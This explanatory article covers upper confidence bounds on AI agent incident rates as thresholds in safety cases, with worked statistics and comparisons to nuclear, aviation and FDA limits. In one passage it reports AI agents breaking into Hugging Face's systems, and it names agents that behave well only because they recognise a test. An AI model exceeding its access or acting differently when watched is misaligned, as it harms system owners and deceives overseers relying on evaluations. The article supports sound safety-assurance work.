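# Confidence bounds on AI incident rates as thresholds in safety cases

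## What an upper confidence bound says about an incident rate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and autonomous driving write safety cases, usually before a decision to build, license or deploy something. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where assurance used to mean following fixed design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules did not push developers to assess their systems' safety comprehensively, and the safety case emerged as the alternative. Under this approach, reviewers presume that a system is unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

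A safety case can include an upper confidence bound on the rate of serious incidents. To calculate it, the developer runs the system many times, counts the serious incidents, and works out how high the rate could be without making that count surprising. If the bound is below a limit that the developer or a regulator set beforehand, the system may proceed. Some licensing regimes for reactors, aircraft and drugs use similar numerical limits. Researchers disagree about whether the approach suits advanced AI.

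AI companies are new to safety cases. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reported that in September 2026 OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* lists safety cases among the processes the company has introduced. OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and from employee use to release.

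### Where a rate fits in a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components. The scope specifies the system, the setting and the conditions under which the argument holds. The objectives define "safe enough". The arguments connect those objectives to the evidence, which may include test results, evaluation reports and outside experts' findings.

The arguments form a tree with a top claim at its root. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses the top claim "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". More specific claims support it, and each of those rests on further claims or directly on evidence. Safety engineers also search for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or why the evidence might fail to support it. A developer can answer a defeater by investigating it, changing the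 system or changing the argument. The decision-maker should hear about any doubt that remains, which is called residual doubt.

A safety case can include a claim about a rate near the top of its argument. In a sample case, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a probability of 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. To show that a system meets this objective, they sketch an argument that it lacks the capabilities to cause serious harm even if it tried, rather than proposing to count such events. A developer can therefore set a numerical objective without committing to statistical evidence.

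A count of incidents more often supports a claim lower down in the safety case. Suppose the worry is that an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a code terminal, will gain unauthorised access to other people's computers. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The top claim might be that the agent poses no unacceptable risk of such access when it does a certain kind of work. One supporting claim would be that it gains unauthorised access in no more than one run in a million, with the log of past runs as evidence. The developer must also argue that its monitors would have caught an incident, and that the logged runs resemble the work for which it wants approval. These claims have obvious defeaters, since the monitors may have missed something, or the agent may have behaved well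 because it recognised a test.

Barrett and colleagues describe a trade-off between claiming that a system is safe and stating a limit on its risk. A developer can make the absolute claim that the system poses no cyber risk, but it is hard to give anyone much confidence in that. The claim that the probability of harm above a stated size is no more than some percentage is weaker but easier to support. They also relay a recommendation from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, whose Assurance 2.0 method they apply, that a developer arguing for a numerical property should put the number inside the argument and justify it there.

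### The quantities and the decision rule

An incident is an event of a kind and severity defined before counting begins. Exposure is the amount of operation during which incidents are counted, measured in runs, sessions, hours or reactor-years. The incident rate is the expected number of incidents per unit of exposure. Nobody observes this rate directly, but the data provide a point estimate, which is a single best guess. The usual point estimate is the number of events divided by the time at risk, as given in StatsDirect's *Poisson Rate Confidence Interval*, a help page for statistical software. Two incidents in 10,000 runs give a point estimate of 2 per 10,000 runs.

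With no incidents, the same formula gives zero, which is hard to believe. A true rate of zero would mean that the system never has an incident, and Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial*, remarks that this is a very strong statement to base on a finite record. He mentions a common workaround: pretend that the first incident will happen on the next run. After 10,000 runs without an incident, this gives an estimate of 1 in 10,001.

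An upper confidence bound is a more conservative figure. The method used to compute it from the data must give a figure below the true rate in at most a stated share of repetitions, which is 5% for a 95% bound. The estimate of 1 in 10,001 falls far short of this standard. Scholz calculates that such a figure works as an upper bound only at a confidence level of about 63%.

The threshold is the highest incident rate that the decision-maker will accept. Writing U for the upper bound and T for the threshold, the decision rule is:

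accept the system if U ≤ T; otherwise do not accept it.

A refusal under this rule does not imply that the system is dangerous. Ten runs without an incident leave the upper bound at about 26%, even for a harmless system, because ten runs are too few to rule out rates below that.

### The bound for a clean record

Let p be the probability that a single run contains an incident. The probability that one run passes without an incident is 1 − p. If the runs are independent, the probability that n runs in succession all pass is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have a probability of exactly 5%:

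(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

1 − p = 0.05^(1/n)

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This last line is the exact bound. A shorter version follows from taking natural logarithms of the first line, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So p ≈ 2.996/n, or in round figures:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set it out for physicians in their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, though according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* the medical literature was discussing the rule by 1975. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented it to surgeons who were reporting perfect records in keyhole surgery. They collected published series of appendix and gallbladder operations, none of which included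 a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series. The approximation is close even for small numbers of patients. With 20 patients, it gives an upper bound of 15%, compared with an exact value of 14%.

Suppose the AI agent has completed 10,000 runs and nobody has found an incident in any of them. The exact bound is 2.995 in 10,000, and the rule of three gives 3 in 10,000, or about one run in 3,300. The agent would easily meet a threshold of 1 in 1,000, for which 3,000 clean runs would have been enough, but the bound is 300 times too high for a threshold of 1 in a million.

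Rearranging the formula shows that a threshold T requires about n = 3/T clean runs. A threshold of one in a million therefore requires about 3 million, or 2,995,731 by the exact formula. Each tenfold cut in the threshold multiplies the number of runs by ten. Ruling out a higher failure rate takes far fewer runs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful output from a model. By its calculation, 298 prompts keep the chance of wrongly certifying a model with a 1% harm rate to about 5%. AdvBench, a benchmark of 520 prompts, is therefore large enough for that purpose.

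Three million runs are enough only if none of them produces an incident, and a system that meets the threshold may still produce one. Scholz advises anyone planning such a test to run the trials and "hope for the best, namely 0 events". An agent whose true rate is half the threshold, or one incident in two million runs, would produce 1.5 incidents on average in 3 million runs and has only a 22% chance of producing none. To have a 95% chance of passing, an agent would need a true rate of roughly one incident in 58 million runs. A zero-incident test of minimum length therefore rejects many acceptable systems.

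### The bound when incidents have occurred

A longer test can leave room for some incidents. The standard tool is the Poisson distribution, which describes the number of rare, independent events in a fixed amount of exposure. It also handles exposure that does not come in separate runs, such as hours of operation. If the expected number of incidents over the whole exposure is μ, the probability of seeing c or fewer is

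e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2! + … + μᶜ/c!)

The upper bound on μ is the value that makes this probability 5%. Dividing it by the exposure gives the upper bound on the rate. When c = 0, the equation is e^(−μ) = 0.05, so μ = 2.996, which gives the rule of three. For higher counts the equation has no such simple solution, but the bound on μ equals half the 95th percentile of a chi-square distribution with 2(c + 1) degrees of freedom, which any statistics package can compute. The numerators below come from the reference table *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable*, and the other columns apply them to the agent.

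| Incidents found | 95% one-sided numerator | Point estimate after 10,000 runs | Upper bound after 10,000 runs | Runs needed for a threshold of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 in 10,000 | 3.00 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 1 in 10,000 | 4.74 in 10,000 | 4.74 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 2 in 10,000 | 6.30 in 10,000 | 6.30 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 3 in 10,000 | 7.75 in 10,000 | 7.75 million |
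| 6 | 11.84 | 6 in 10,000 | 11.84 in 10,000 | 11.84 million |

As incidents accumulate, the gap between the bound and the point estimate shrinks relative to the estimate. The bound is nearly five times the estimate after one incident and about twice the estimate after six. After thirty, the numerator is 40.69 and the bound is about a third higher than the estimate.

For separate runs, one can also use the exact binomial bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. It comes from the same kind of equation, with binomial probabilities in place of Poisson ones. When incidents are rare, the two bounds are nearly equal. In Scholz's example of 12 events in 1,600 trials, the binomial bound is 1.212%. Dividing the Poisson numerator for 12 events, 19.44, by 1,600 gives 1.215%.

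Other sources may give 3.69 instead of 3.00 as the numerator for a record with no incidents. That figure comes from a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. A safety threshold concerns only the upper end, so the one-sided figure is the relevant one. The numerator for a clean record rises with the confidence level, to 4.61 at 99% and 6.91 at 99.9%. Moving from 95% to 99.9% confidence therefore takes 2.3 times as many runs for the same threshold, while lowering the threshold tenfold at the same confidence takes ten times as many.

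The last column of the table assumes that the developer chose the number of runs in advance. Suppose the developer instead plans for 3 million runs but, after one incident, extends the test to 4.74 million and passes the system if there is no second incident. An unacceptable system then has two chances to pass. An agent with a true rate just above one in a million has a 5% chance of passing at the first stage and a further 2.6% chance at the second, or 7.6% in total. More extensions would raise this total further. Statisticians have methods for tests with several stopping points, but the plain numerators do not account for such extensions.

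### What the 95% refers to

The 95% describes how reliable the method is, not the probability that the system being tested is safe. If many developers tested many systems and each computed a bound this way, at least 95% of the bounds would be at or above the true incident rates of those systems.

Suppose 100 agents are tested against a threshold of one incident per million runs, and each completes 3 million runs. If their true rates are all just above the threshold, about five will have no incidents and pass. If their true rates are all one in a billion, nearly all will pass. The agents that pass get the same upper bound at the same confidence level in both cases, but none of them meets the threshold in the first case and all of them do in the second. Estimating the probability that a particular system meets the threshold therefore requires a view of which rates were plausible before the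 test, which Bayesian methods can include.

Scholz points out that a statement of this kind involves two risks: p itself, which is the risk in future operation, and the risk that the data were unusually favorable and p exceeds the bound. More testing can reduce the second risk but not the first. He knew of no research on how to balance the two.

The confidence level also differs from confidence in the safety case, which Barrett and colleagues treat as a degree of belief that the argument as a whole supports its top claim. In a small fragment of a cyber-misuse case, with seven components that all had to hold, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component to reach 95% for the fragment. A rate claim would be one component among several, and calculating its bound correctly would not reduce doubts about the others.

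The bound is also not a forecast. If the agent with 10,000 clean runs does a million more, multiplying by the bound gives 300 incidents. That is close to the worst figure the record allows, and the likely number may be far smaller. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler et al., 2002) warns that upper bounds chosen for caution can backfire when used in further predictions or decisions. The bound can also mislead when comparing systems. An agent with 1,000 clean runs has a bound ten times as high as one with 10,000 because there is less evidence about it. The higher bound does not mean that the true risk is higher, a point Eypasch and colleagues stress about small surgical series.

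### What the bound covers, and what it assumes

A bound applies only to the events that someone counted. If "incident" means unauthorised access, 10,000 runs without an incident provide no information about deleted files or leaked passwords. The count also leaves out any incident that nobody detected. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking two questions about any report of zero events, namely how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers followed and for how long. The rule of three uses the answer to the second question and assumes that detection was adequate.

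The bound also applies only to the conditions under which the incidents were counted. Kaur argues that a harm rate can change even when the model doesn't, because it also depends on how testers try to elicit the harm, the rule they use to score an output as harmful, the threat they have in mind and how they sample the trials. The agent's 10,000 runs used one version of the model, with a particular set of tools and permissions, on a particular mix of tasks.

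The formulas assume that the runs are independent and that the incident rate is constant. Independence means that an incident in one run makes an incident in another neither more nor less likely. The derivation relied on this when it multiplied 1 − p by itself n times, and a single fault that could affect many runs at once would violate it. A constant rate requires the mix of tasks, the agent and its surroundings to stay the same throughout the count. Some tasks can be riskier than others, as long as each run takes its task at random from the same mix, because p is then the average over that mix. These conditions must also stay the same after the count, since the bound applies to future operation only, in Scholz's words, "under the same set of conditions". An update to the model, a new tool or a different group of users can each change p. The developer must then start the count again or give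 a reason why the old runs are still evidence about the new system.

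## How nuclear, aviation and drug regulators use numerical limits

Nuclear, aviation and drug regulators compare a risk figure with a limit before granting approval, but the methods for getting that figure differ. Engineers calculate the frequency of reactor accidents and aircraft losses from a model of the design. To check whether a reactor's fuel would stay cool enough in an accident, they run a simulation many times and take a cautious figure from the results. Researchers testing a drug count outcomes in patients.

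### Calculating the frequency of reactor accidents

Core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and breaks down, is too rare to count at any one plant. By the rule of three, showing that it happens less than once in 10,000 reactor-years would take about 30,000 reactor-years without a case, or three centuries for a fleet of 100 reactors. Engineers instead use probabilistic risk assessment, in which they split an accident into more common failures, estimate how likely each one is, and combine the estimates.

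They do this with two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a disturbance, such as a loss of grid power, and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and traces the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

Suppose that a plant loses grid power once in 20 years and then needs one of its two emergency generators. Each generator fails on 2% of the occasions when operators need it. If the failures were independent, both generators would fail on 0.04% of occasions. Contaminated fuel could also stop both at once, and suppose that this happens on a further 0.1%. The fault tree then gives about 0.14% for the loss of both. If a backup pump fails 5% of the time, this path through the event tree has a frequency of

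0.05 × 0.0014 × 0.05 = 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year.

The plant's core-damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of every path that ends in core damage. In this example, the contaminated fuel, a common cause, accounts for more than two-thirds of the total. An analyst who overlooked it would have calculated 1 × 10⁻⁶.

### The US safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted safety goals for reactors in 1986. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history by Hossein Nourbakhsh, describes how the goals were developed. In 1973 the staff of the NRC's predecessor suggested that serious accidents should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but nobody had a method for calculating such figures until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor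 Safeguards urged the agency to consider quantitative goals, and in 1980 the committee proposed a trial set.

The committee's proposal included a goal of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, or one in 10,000, for large-scale fuel melting, and a separate limit on large releases of radioactive material once fuel had melted. The committee did not want to rely on prevention alone, because it thought engineers would struggle to demonstrate a melt frequency much below 10⁻⁴ with very high confidence. Sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures made the calculation too uncertain.

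Under the health goals that the NRC adopted, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the other risks that the public faces. Engineers rarely work with this goal directly. NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), a guide for operators who want to change a licensed plant, uses two substitutes, measured per reactor-year: a frequency of 10⁻⁴ for core damage and 10⁻⁵ for large early releases of radioactive material. Core-damage frequency stands in for the risk of death from cancer years later, and the frequency of large early releases for the risk of early death. In 1998, the advisory committee recommended that the Commission raise core-damage frequency from an objective to a fundamental goal, with a value of 10⁻⁴ (NRC, 2000).

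Under the 2018 guide, NRC staff look first at how much a proposed change would increase the core-damage frequency.

| Calculated increase per reactor-year | How NRC staff treat the request |
|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | They consider it without requiring a calculation of the plant's total |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | They consider it only if the operator can reasonably show a total below 10⁻⁴ |
| Above 10⁻⁵ | They do not normally consider it |

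The scheme for large early releases is the same, with every figure ten times lower.

### Why the nuclear figure is a mean

Analysts do not know the inputs to a risk assessment exactly, so they give each failure rate a probability distribution. They carry these distributions through the calculation to get a distribution for the core-damage frequency. NRC staff compare the mean of that distribution, rather than its upper end, with the guideline.

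The choice can decide whether a plant passes. Failure rates often have a lognormal distribution, which looks like a bell curve when plotted on a logarithmic scale. Engineers describe its width by an error factor, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. Take a plant with a mean core-damage frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and an error factor of 10:

σ = ln 10 / 1.645 = 1.40

median = mean / e^(σ²/2) = 5 × 10⁻⁵ / 2.66 ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻⁵

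95th percentile = 10 × median ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻⁴

Here σ is the standard deviation on the logarithmic scale. The plant passes because its mean is half the guideline, but its 95th percentile is nearly twice the guideline. Under this distribution, the true frequency has about a 12% probability of exceeding 10⁻⁴. If the NRC used the 95th percentile instead of the mean, a plant with this error factor would need a mean below about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ to pass.

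This 95th percentile also differs from the 95% confidence bound computed from a clean record. The distribution expresses how strongly the analyst believes in each possible value, assuming the model is correct. The NRC recognises two further kinds of uncertainty. Experts may disagree about how to model something, such as human performance or common causes of failure. The model may also leave something out, which makes the size of the missing risk difficult or impossible to determine. The NRC gives the example of how a plant's organisation affects its safety, which analysts cannot yet calculate explicitly.

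For these reasons the NRC treats the numerical guideline as one part of a larger safety argument. It calls the lines between the regions in its guide "intentionally blurry", and its staff examine a request more closely as the result approaches a line. An operator must also keep adequate safety margins, monitor the effects of the change, and preserve defence in depth, which is the use of several layers of protection so that no single failure leads to disaster.

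### US reactor licensing in 2026

New US licensing rules give risk assessment a larger role but do not set a numerical limit. NRC (2026) announced Part 53, an additional route for licensing reactors, on 25 March, and the rule took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Applicants can still choose the older Parts 50 and 52, which the agency developed mainly for large water-cooled reactors. *Navigating Nuclear* (K&L Gates, 2026) describes risk assessment as largely a complement to those rules' prescriptive requirements. Under Part 53, risk assessment is central to deciding which equipment matters for safety and to planning for emergencies and security.

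Part 53 also drops the single-failure criterion, an older design rule about the failure of any one component. NRC's *Part 53* explains that this criterion did not explicitly account for how much the component contributed to risk. Applicants can support their designs with probabilistic risk assessment, other systematic evaluations of risk, or a combination of the two.

The rule's text, in eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*, contains no figure comparable to 10⁻⁴. Applicants must use "comprehensive risk metrics" and meet objectives that the NRC finds acceptable, and they propose both themselves. Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* criticises the rule for having no single, transparent standard of "safe enough", which gives applicants flexibility but leaves them uncertain. In August, NRC (2026) published draft guidance on metrics and objectives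 its staff would accept, with comments due by 21 September.

*NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, in the National Law Review, describes a proposed test for very small reactors that is based on the consequences of an accident. Under the NRC's proposed Part 57, applicants would have to show that an accident would meet a dose limit of 1 rem at the site boundary, and the reactor could hold no more than 10 metric tons of nuclear fuel material. An applicant could therefore qualify by showing that even a bad accident would do limited harm, without first estimating how often one would happen.

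On 1 July 2026 the NRC also proposed a package of 17 measures that would rewrite much of its older rules, Parts 50 and 52. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the agency was aiming for Commission review of a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

In a separate final rule, the NRC allowed applicants to reuse test data from reactor projects run by the Departments of Energy and Defense. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* reports that some commenters objected because those projects had different risk thresholds and containment protocols from civilian reactors. The NRC replied that it would still review each application independently and had not changed its safety requirements. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reports that guidance for these applications took effect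 on 23 November.

### Aircraft and protection systems

Aviation has a much lower limit. In the United States, a system failure that would normally destroy an airliner and kill many people should have a probability below one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. The limits are looser for less severe failures. The range is 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ for failures that could seriously injure or kill a small number of passengers, and 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ for those that would cause passengers distress or possibly injuries. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) collects these figures from US aviation guidance, along with limits from other industries.

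No manufacturer could demonstrate the 10⁻⁹ figure by flying. It would take 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, and a thousand aircraft flying 4,000 hours a year each would need 750 years to complete them. Manufacturers analyse the design instead, using fault trees and similar methods. Suppose that an aircraft has three hydraulic systems and remains controllable as long as one of them works. If each fails with a probability of one in 1,000 per flight hour, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same hour is

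10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹.

Tests can support part of this calculation. If a hydraulic system runs for 3,000 hours without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about one per 1,000 hours. But the same tests provide almost no evidence that the systems fail independently. If debris from an engine cut all three lines once in a million flight hours, the true rate of losing all three would be a thousand times the limit, and the tests would very probably not reveal it. The engineers would have to find the problem by studying where the lines run.

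Some equipment, such as the system that shuts down a reactor when sensors detect dangerous conditions, only has to work when something else has gone wrong. Engineers rate such equipment by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails on a given occasion when it is needed. The international standard IEC 61508 has four levels for equipment that operates rarely. The highest permitted probability falls from one in 10 at the first level to one in 10,000 at the fourth, according to Zamalloa-Chion.

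Testing can demonstrate these figures more easily. Even the fourth level would take only about 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure, provided the simulations resemble real emergencies. Multiplying the probability of failure per emergency by the frequency of emergencies gives an accident rate. If a reactor needs an emergency shutdown once in ten years and its protection system fails once in 1,000 demands, shutdown will fail about once in 10,000 years.

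The probability of failure is harder to calculate from a design when the system relies on software. Engineers can collect data on how often mechanical parts wear out, but software fails because of faults in its specification or code. Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, has a reactor protection system that relies on software, so engineers cannot obtain its failure probability by looking up the failure rates of its parts.

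### The 95/95 criterion for simulated accidents

Nuclear engineers also draw samples, but from a computer model rather than from operating reactors. They do this for loss-of-coolant accidents, in which a reactor loses the water that cools its fuel. The main worry is the cladding, the metal tubing around the fuel. *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion* (Kloos and Pointner, 2016) gives one safety criterion, which requires a probability of at least 95%, at a stated confidence level, that the hottest point on the cladding does not exceed 1,200 °C. When the confidence level is also 95%, engineers call this the 95/95 criterion.

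The temperature depends on quantities that engineers know only roughly, such as how quickly heat passes from the fuel to the remaining water. An analyst draws a random value for each of these quantities, runs the simulation, records the highest cladding temperature, and repeats the process with new values. A formula named after the statistician Samuel Wilks gives the number of runs needed before the highest result across all runs can serve as a bound.

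Let t be the 95th percentile, the temperature that 95% of all possible runs would stay below. Each run has a 0.95 chance of landing below t. The highest of n results is too low to serve as a bound only if every run lands below t, which has a probability of 0.95ⁿ. The analyst needs this to be under 5%:

0.95⁵⁸ = 0.0510

0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485

So at least 59 runs are needed. If the highest of the 59 temperatures is below 1,200 °C, the reactor meets the criterion. The calculation doesn't assume any particular shape for the distribution. Statisticians call the result a tolerance bound because it covers a stated share of the possible outcomes with a stated level of confidence.

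This is the equation for a clean record, with p set to 5%. The rule of three gives almost the same answer, 3/0.05 = 60. The criterion requires only 59 runs because it leaves 5% of the possible outcomes uncovered. That 5% applies only to accidents that have already begun, so it does not measure how often accidents happen.

*Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*, from Sandia National Laboratories, attributes the formula's popularity in the nuclear industry to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulation. However, the bound it gives is often far too high. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested it on a distribution whose true 95th percentile was 1.645. With 59 runs, the formula gave 2.313, about 41% too high.

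Analysts can reduce the excess by doing more runs and using a lower-ranked result. The second-highest of 93 runs meets the same 95/95 standard, as does the third-highest of 124. *APR1400 LBLOCA uncertainty quantification by Monte Carlo method* applied the formula to a simulated loss-of-coolant accident and found that the third-highest result was still nearly 100 °C above the true 95th percentile. That excess alone could make a reactor fail the criterion.

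An analyst can make simulation runs independent by controlling how the computer draws the inputs. But more runs cannot correct an error in the simulation's physics or a badly chosen range for an input.

### Counting heart attacks in diabetes trials

Drug regulators have set limits on events that researchers observe directly. In 2007, a combined analysis of earlier trials raised concerns that rosiglitazone (Avandia), a widely used diabetes drug, increased the risk of heart attacks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded with new recommendations for drug companies (Mezher, 2020, *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs*).

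Those recommendations, in FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), concerned the risk ratio, which is the rate of serious cardiovascular events among patients taking the new drug divided by the rate in a control group. If 20 in every 1,000 control patients have such an event each year and 26 in every 1,000 do on the drug, the ratio is 1.3. Before applying for approval, a company should show that the upper end of the ratio's two-sided 95% confidence interval was below 1.8. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, and the drug's benefits still justified approval, the company would generally have to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. A company that had already shown this might not need another trial.

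Lowering the limit from 1.8 to 1.3 requires about five times as many events. With two groups of equal size and d events in total, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is roughly 2/√d. If a drug has no effect on cardiovascular risk, a trial therefore needs about 122 events for a 90% chance of meeting the 1.8 limit and about 611 for the same chance of meeting the 1.3 limit.

The FDA also recommended that an independent committee decide which events counted, without knowing which treatment each patient had received. It advised including older patients and those with advanced disease or kidney problems, because they were likely to take the drug once it was on sale and would have enough events to measure. It said the usual trials of three to six months were probably too short and suggested a minimum of two years.

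An upper confidence limit below the threshold was not always enough. The FDA said, for example, that a best estimate of 1.5 with an upper limit just under 1.8 would not be reassuring. Confidence intervals for ratios are roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so the lower limit here would be about 1.5²/1.8 = 1.25. The whole interval would then lie above 1, which is strong evidence that the drug does harm, but a rule based only on the upper limit would pass it.

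None of the later outcome trials identified an increased cardiovascular risk, according to Mezher. The limits may have been stricter than these drugs required, although companies may also have abandoned riskier drugs before running such trials. An advisory committee discussed the trials in October 2018, and FDA drew on that discussion in draft guidance issued in March 2020. The draft, which FDA said would replace the 2008 recommendations, extended the safety assessment beyond cardiovascular risk.

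### Which practice an AI threshold resembles

An upper confidence bound on an AI agent's incident rate most resembles the FDA's rule. In both cases, someone defines the events in advance, counts them, and compares the upper end of a confidence interval with a limit. The FDA's task was easier because heart attacks and strokes are common among people with diabetes, so a large trial could record hundreds of them. The FDA also had a control group to show how many events to expect without the drug, so it could set its limits on a ratio, whereas an AI threshold of one incident in a million runs is an absolute rate.

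If a developer tests the agent on randomly drawn simulated tasks, the procedure also resembles the 95/95 method, and the bound is likewise only as reliable as the simulation.

The threshold may be closer in size to a nuclear or aviation limit, although runs, reactor-years and flight hours are different units. Engineers show that a system meets those very low limits by modelling how it can fail, including how its safeguards might fail together. US nuclear regulators then compare the mean of the calculated distribution with their guideline. A developer who had to show an upper bound of one in a million from observed runs alone would therefore be using the FDA's method to meet a limit more like those for reactors and aircraft.

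## The case for making an upper bound the condition for deployment

Some researchers want regulators to set a maximum failure rate for an AI system and allow its use only if the upper confidence bound on its failure rate does not exceed that maximum. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose this for high-risk systems and use aviation as their model. They note that developers are expected to keep risk acceptable under both the EU's AI Act and the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but neither document gives an acceptable rate or a method for checking whether a system meets it.

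### What a stated number adds

Outsiders can challenge a claim that an agent has at most one incident in a million runs more easily than a claim that it is "adequately safe", which they can do little to test. Levy and Perl most value that anyone can retest the system against the same limit under the same conditions, and that the result "either confirms or defeats the original certificate".

A short retest without incidents proves little, but refuting a certificate can take far fewer runs than earning it. Suppose an agent passed with 3 million runs without an incident, and an auditor then does 100,000 more. If the agent's incident rate were one in a million, the auditor would have only a 0.5% chance of finding two or more incidents, so finding two would be strong evidence that the rate is higher. Combining the retest with the original runs would also raise the upper bound to about two in a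 million.

A short record leaves the upper bound too high to pass, so the rule also puts the burden of proof on the developer, as safety cases generally do. Levy and Perl contrast this with current practice, which relies on usage guidelines, disclaimers and human overseers. They cite research showing that people overseeing many automated decisions tend to trust the machine too much.

Fixing the limit in advance also makes it harder for a developer to adjust its standard to suit the result. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable once they have seen the estimate. It adds that limits in common units, such as expected deaths, would let a company treat cyber and biological risks consistently. The company can also choose how to meet a limit on risk, so the rule need not change when safety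 methods improve.

These advantages depend on comparing the limit with the upper bound instead of the best estimate. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an organisation accepts a system because its estimated risk score of 0.18 is below the threshold of 0.25. The score is not necessarily a failure rate, but if it were, nine failures in 50 tests would give an estimate of 0.18 and a 95% upper bound of about 0.29, so the organisation would reject the system. Ninety failures in 500 tests would give the same estimate but an upper bound of about 0.21, so the organisation would accept it.

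Lee and colleagues do ask for confidence intervals elsewhere in their method. They apply the method to a system that uses GPT-4o to replace one of two human reviewers of government tenders. In 200 synthetic cases, the human and AI reviewers were inconsistent 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two humans. The developers' limit was 5%, and Lee and colleagues report that the result stayed within it after statistical analysis. But if each case counted as either consistent or inconsistent, 2.8% would be five or six cases, and the exact upper bound would be slightly above 5% either way. A regulator who wanted a firm rule would have to specify the statistical method as well as the limit.

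### What *Bounding the Black Box* certifies

In Levy and Perl's procedure, a public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions in which it must hold, such as a certain amount of noise in a camera image. Levy and Perl compare this to setting a speed limit, which accepts some accidents in return for mobility. The developer then uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to calculate an upper bound on the system's failure probability, and the system passes if that bound is no higher than the authority's maximum.

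RoMA starts with one input the system classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian. It makes many randomly altered copies and records the highest confidence score the system gives to a wrong answer on each one. If these scores follow a bell curve, or do so after a standard transformation, RoMA uses the curve to estimate how often an alteration would cause an error. gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of inputs, averages the results, and uses Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin for sampling error.

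The certificate covers random disturbances to inputs that the system would otherwise get right. It leaves out deliberate attacks, unfamiliar conditions and any photograph that the system misreads even when unaltered. Within those limits, the procedure is practical for a regulator because it requires the system's confidence scores but no access to its internal workings. The developer can also repeat it after every update.

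In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl rely on earlier tests of RoMA and report no new experiments. One test compared RoMA with exact calculations on small aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons. RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact probabilities and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. Another test gave language models text with random typing errors. RoMA estimated their robustness at 94.44% and 93.94%. The true figures were 94.61% and 93.84%, so the second estimate was slightly too favourable.

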